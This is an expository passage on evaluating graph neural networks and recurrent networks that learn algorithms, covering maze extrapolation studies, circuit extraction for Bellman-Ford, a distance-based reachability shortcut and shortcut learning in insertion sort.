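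The whole-instance score has the opposite weakness, because a score near zero could mean one wrong pair of nodes per graph or dozens. Ye and colleagues used this score for their transformer that failed on two separate chains. When the outputs are distances, the designer also has to choose a tolerance, such as 1% at every node, and should report both the largest error in each graph and the average.

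### Random starts and repeated passes

Three training runs are often too few. About 5.5% of the adders that Price and colleagues trained handled much longer carries than the rest. A designer who trained three copies would have an 84% chance of getting none of these, and the chance would still be 10% with 40 copies. Designers should report each run's results separately, because the average of a few good runs and many bad ones doesn't reflect how either group performed.

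When comparing two training methods, the designer should use the same random starting weights for both. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) does this for methods that teach a network to ignore irrelevant changes to a graph. Such training could also make a network ignore changes that matter, so the study includes edits that are certain to change the correct answer. It compares networks with the same starting weights on the same pairs of graphs, using McNemar's exact test, which counts only the pairs where one network responds to the edit and the other doesn't. This removes much of the variation from the starting weights and the test graphs.

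The last step is to feed the network's output back into it, as Nerem and colleagues did for three passes. Path graphs are the best test, because each pass should extend the correct distances by a known number of edges. If every pass makes distances 0.1% too long, the total error reaches 172% after 1,000 passes. If the errors are random, independent and typically 0.1% in either direction, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is about 3%. A plot of error against the number of passes can therefore distinguish a systematic fault from noise.

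### Mazes with a different start or with loops

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) showed why it matters to change properties separately in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They tested two published networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, which repeat the same layers until they find the route. The training mazes were 9 × 9, always started at a dead end, and had no loops, so each had only one route to the goal.

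When only the maze size changed, both networks extrapolated well. After 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 × 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but became less accurate above 59 × 59.

The researchers then allowed the start to have more than one open neighbour. On 9 × 9 mazes, the size used in training, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. It fell further as the number of neighbours rose, and more repetitions didn't help. The share of failures stayed about the same on larger mazes, so this weakness had little to do with size. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the mazes contained loops.

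DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops suggested that it had learned dead-end filling. This simple algorithm blocks every cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats until no such cell remains. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route. Cells on a loop always have at least two open neighbours, so the algorithm never removes the loop. DT-Net's answers also kept the loops. On 143,000 mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops, all with a dead-end start, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

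Dead-end filling works even when the start isn't a dead end, because it fills the extra branches there like any others. DT-Net's failures on such mazes show that it had learned only an approximation of the algorithm. An ordinary test on larger mazes would not have revealed either problem.

The study also complicates the common explanation that such networks extrapolate because their internal state settles at a fixed point. PI-Net's state always settled, but its answers were sometimes wrong. On most mazes, DT-Net's state kept alternating between two points even though its answers were right. A rule that stops a network only when its state no longer changes might therefore never stop one that has already found the route.

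### Retraining on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes with loops. They kept the size at 9 × 9 and made loops by opening each remaining wall with probability $p$. According to the preprint, *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), each data set had 100,000 mazes, with 90% for training and 10% for validation, and training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data). The start was still a dead end, so the new mazes added only one of the two missing features.

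Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. The researchers attribute this to a tiny fraction of mazes with loops, but the fraction is larger than $p$ suggests. A 9 × 9 image represents a 5 × 5 grid of cells with 40 possible openings between neighbouring cells. A maze without loops uses 24 of them, leaving 16 walls. Opening any of these walls creates a loop, so the probability of at least one loop is $1-(1-p)^{16}$.

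| $p$ | 9 × 9 mazes with a loop | 29 × 29 mazes with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 81% | Nearly 100% |

The networks retrained on mazes with loops were more accurate overall but extrapolated less well to larger mazes. Some of this decline may come from the loops, since a larger maze with the same $p$ has many more of them. But DT-Net trained without loops had solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, using a consistent procedure that was wrong on loops. The retrained networks were less consistent, and the researchers could no longer match them to any algorithm.

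The overall score hides this loss because it averages over all test mazes, and most of them have loops. A designer who adds a family of edge cases should therefore rerun every earlier test, including those the previous network passed.

### Isolating the effect of the training data

To measure what a designed set contributes, the designer also has to train a separate model on random instances, keeping everything else the same. Varying the penalty and the architecture too gives eight combinations. In the table, an aligned architecture is one whose parts correspond to the algorithm's, such as a min-aggregation network for Bellman–Ford, and the general architecture is a transformer.

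| Training data | Sparsity penalty | Aligned architecture | General architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Yes | Nerem and colleagues, Wittig and colleagues, *MINAR* | – |
| Designed | No | Nerem and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues |
| Random | Yes | – | – |
| Random | No | Xu and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues |

Most of the entries can't be compared directly because they come from different tasks. The transformer results concern search, and the aligned-network results concern shortest paths. Nerem and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty within their own study, and Saparov and colleagues isolated the effect of the data in theirs, without using a penalty.

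For Bellman–Ford, the most important missing case is still an aligned network trained with the penalty on random data. If its test error were near 0.006, as it was for the penalised network with designed data, that would mean the designed set had added nothing to accuracy. If the error were closer to the unpenalised network's 0.288, that would show the network needed both the penalty and the designed graphs.

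A fair comparison would give both networks the same random start and the same number of training examples and steps. The designer should tune the penalty separately for each data set, since a strength that suits one may be wrong for the other. The test should use families of graphs that are absent from both training sets, because a test full of long paths would favour the designed set and a test of Erdős–Rényi graphs would favour the random one.

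The maze experiments come close to this design. Knutson and colleagues changed only the share of loops, kept the number of mazes and epochs fixed, and repeated the comparison with three architectures. The two that repeat their layers, DT-Net and the new IT-Net, generalised almost equally well, which suggested to the researchers that the data mattered more than the choice of network. The experiments did not include a sparsity penalty.

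### What a perfect test score leaves open

One wrong answer on a valid instance proves that a network does not carry out the algorithm exactly, but right answers can't prove that it does. If a network makes no errors on $N$ instances drawn at random from a distribution, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below about $3/N$. DT-Net was tested on 100 mazes of each size, so even a perfect score at one size would allow an error rate of about 3%. The bound doesn't apply to other distributions, such as mazes whose start isn't a dead end.

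A claim about all inputs has to be based on the weights themselves. One way is to prove that any network meeting a certain condition computes the right function, and then check that the trained network meets it. In the theorem of Nerem and colleagues, the condition is a low penalised loss on the designed set. Such a proof covers only the cases in its assumptions. Nerem and colleagues' theorem is limited to $K$ rounds, and *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* limits the number of neighbours per node and the precision of the numbers. The other way is to work out from the weights what the network computes, which is practical only if few weights matter.

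### Extracting the Bellman–Ford circuit

*MINAR* looks for a circuit, a small set of connections between neurons that can do the whole network's work. For shortest paths, the method has four steps:

1. Run the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy. In the copy, all edge weights are 0, the source starts at 1,000 (the number that represents infinity) and every other node starts at 0.
2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference between the two outputs. The estimate multiplies the change in the sending neuron's activity by the gradient of the loss at the receiving neuron.
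3. Start with the highest-scoring connections, and add a complete path from input to output through each one.
4. Test the circuit without the rest of the network, and the network without the circuit.

*MINAR* applied this to a two-layer network trained with an L1 penalty on the designed set for two rounds, plus eight extra paths. The circuit needed only ten of the 18,240 connections, the minimum that the theory predicts. Its test error was 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the whole network, and removing it raised the error to more than 21,000. Four more training runs produced circuits with the same function but different neurons. The error measure included only nodes within two edges of the source, so unreached nodes could not make the error look smaller.

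Because the circuit has only ten weights, a designer can write it out as two updates and check that it multiplies every distance and edge weight by 1 overall. That check applies to graphs of every size, but it covers only the circuit, because the other 18,230 weights may be small rather than exactly zero. The designer could set them to zero and use the circuit by itself, which would not have reduced accuracy in this test.

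This clarity depends on the network being sparse. *MINAR* also studied a network trained on seven graph algorithms at once, which had 99,712 connections and was right on only 36% of depth-first search outputs in larger graphs. The method could identify which connections mattered for each task and which ones related tasks shared, but the circuits had hundreds of connections or more, and locating a circuit doesn't show that its computation is correct.

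### A shortcut that the test set missed

In another experiment, *MINAR* trained a network to predict both shortest-path distances and whether each node was reachable from the source within two steps. Reachability depends only on which edges exist, not on their weights, so breadth-first search can compute it. The network classified reachability correctly for every node in a test set of 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes each.

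The circuit nevertheless contained no separate search. It had 11 connections and was almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. If $z$ is the network's internal value for the distance, its reachability score was

$$-0.2927\,z + 2.6463$$

A positive score means "reachable", so the network gives this answer only when $z$ is below about 9.04. It computes the distance and calls a node reachable if the distance is small enough.

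According to this formula, multiplying all edge weights by a large enough number would push $z$ above 9.04 for every node except the source. The circuit would then classify all those nodes as unreachable, although no edges had been added or removed. Testing with larger weights could therefore have exposed the shortcut, which testing on larger graphs with ordinary weights did not. This prediction is for the circuit alone, which classified 98.3% of nodes correctly, and the complete network might behave slightly differently.

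### Why the circuit generalised later than the network

The network worked well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, but the ten connections of the final circuit didn't work when tested alone until about epoch 3,000. *MINAR* explains the delay by extracting circuits from intermediate stages of training.

| Epoch | Connections in the working circuit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 |
| 2,000 | 31 |
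| 3,000 | 10 |

At epoch 1,000, the network was already carrying out the algorithm, but it spread the work over more connections than it used later. If two units supply 60% and 40% of a sum, for example, either one alone gives too little. The L1 penalty then gradually shifts the work to one unit and removes the other. The extra connections were necessary parts of the early circuit, not leftovers of a shortcut that the network had to unlearn.

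An earlier version of the experiment left out the edges from each node to itself, so the network had to learn to keep an old distance $b$ when the best new offer $a$ was worse. It found the formula

$$\min(a, b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$$

For example, $a = 6$ and $b = 4$ give 6 − 2 = 4. The final circuit had 17 connections and worked on its own only after about 18,000 epochs. A designer who wants to inspect the weights should therefore keep training with the penalty after test accuracy stops improving.

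### Insertion sort without the insertions

Researchers can also check whether a network's intermediate states match the algorithm's. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one by one and moves each left until it is in the right place among the numbers before it. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) trained the standard CLRS network to produce both the intermediate steps and the final answer of this algorithm on lists of 16 numbers. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss for the final answer fell quickly, while the loss for the intermediate steps barely improved.

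The network's output decoder can read an answer from its state after each step. On 64 lists, 13 of these answers were correctly sorted after three steps and 32 after four. The real algorithm didn't finish sorting any of these lists before step 14.

This is good evidence that the network wasn't following insertion sort, but it doesn't show what the network did instead, because the decoder normally reads only the final state. The network may have placed each number by counting how many others were smaller, which is easy when all nodes exchange messages directly. That is also a correct way to sort, so a departure from the expected steps isn't necessarily an error. But it does mean that those steps can't be used to explain or predict the network's behaviour on longer lists.

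Mylonas and Spyropoulos next built a network that follows insertion sort much more closely. After training only on random lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers. However, much of the algorithm was already built into the network or supplied as labels.

| Part of insertion sort | How the network gets it |
|---|---|
| Comparing two neighbouring numbers | Supplied as an exact yes or no |
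| Moving numbers only one place at a time | Built in, because only neighbouring positions share an edge |
| Marking the current positions in the loops | Six predefined states, with the right state as a label at every step |
| Deciding when to swap | Learned from the right list at every step |
| Recognising when a number is in place | Learned from a separate label at every step |

Without the last label, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although it still had all the information it needed and the labels for states and numbers.

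The successful network needed no designed lists because its architecture left little to learn. Each edge connects two nodes, each in one of six states, and has a yes-or-no comparison, so an edge can have at most 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 different inputs. Long lists repeat the situations that occur in short ones. This approach involves designing the network instead of the training set, and the researchers acknowledge that this requires knowing much of the solution in advance.

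The perfect test scores still don't establish that the network works at every length. To recognise when a number is in place, it uses a softmax over all edges to focus on the two positions being compared. Because it has at most 72 different inputs, its softmax scores have a fixed range, so the proof by Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues that the weights spread out as lists grow applies here too. If the relevant edge scored 15 points higher than all the others, it would get more than 99.9% of the weight in a list of 128 numbers but only about 14% in a list of ten million.
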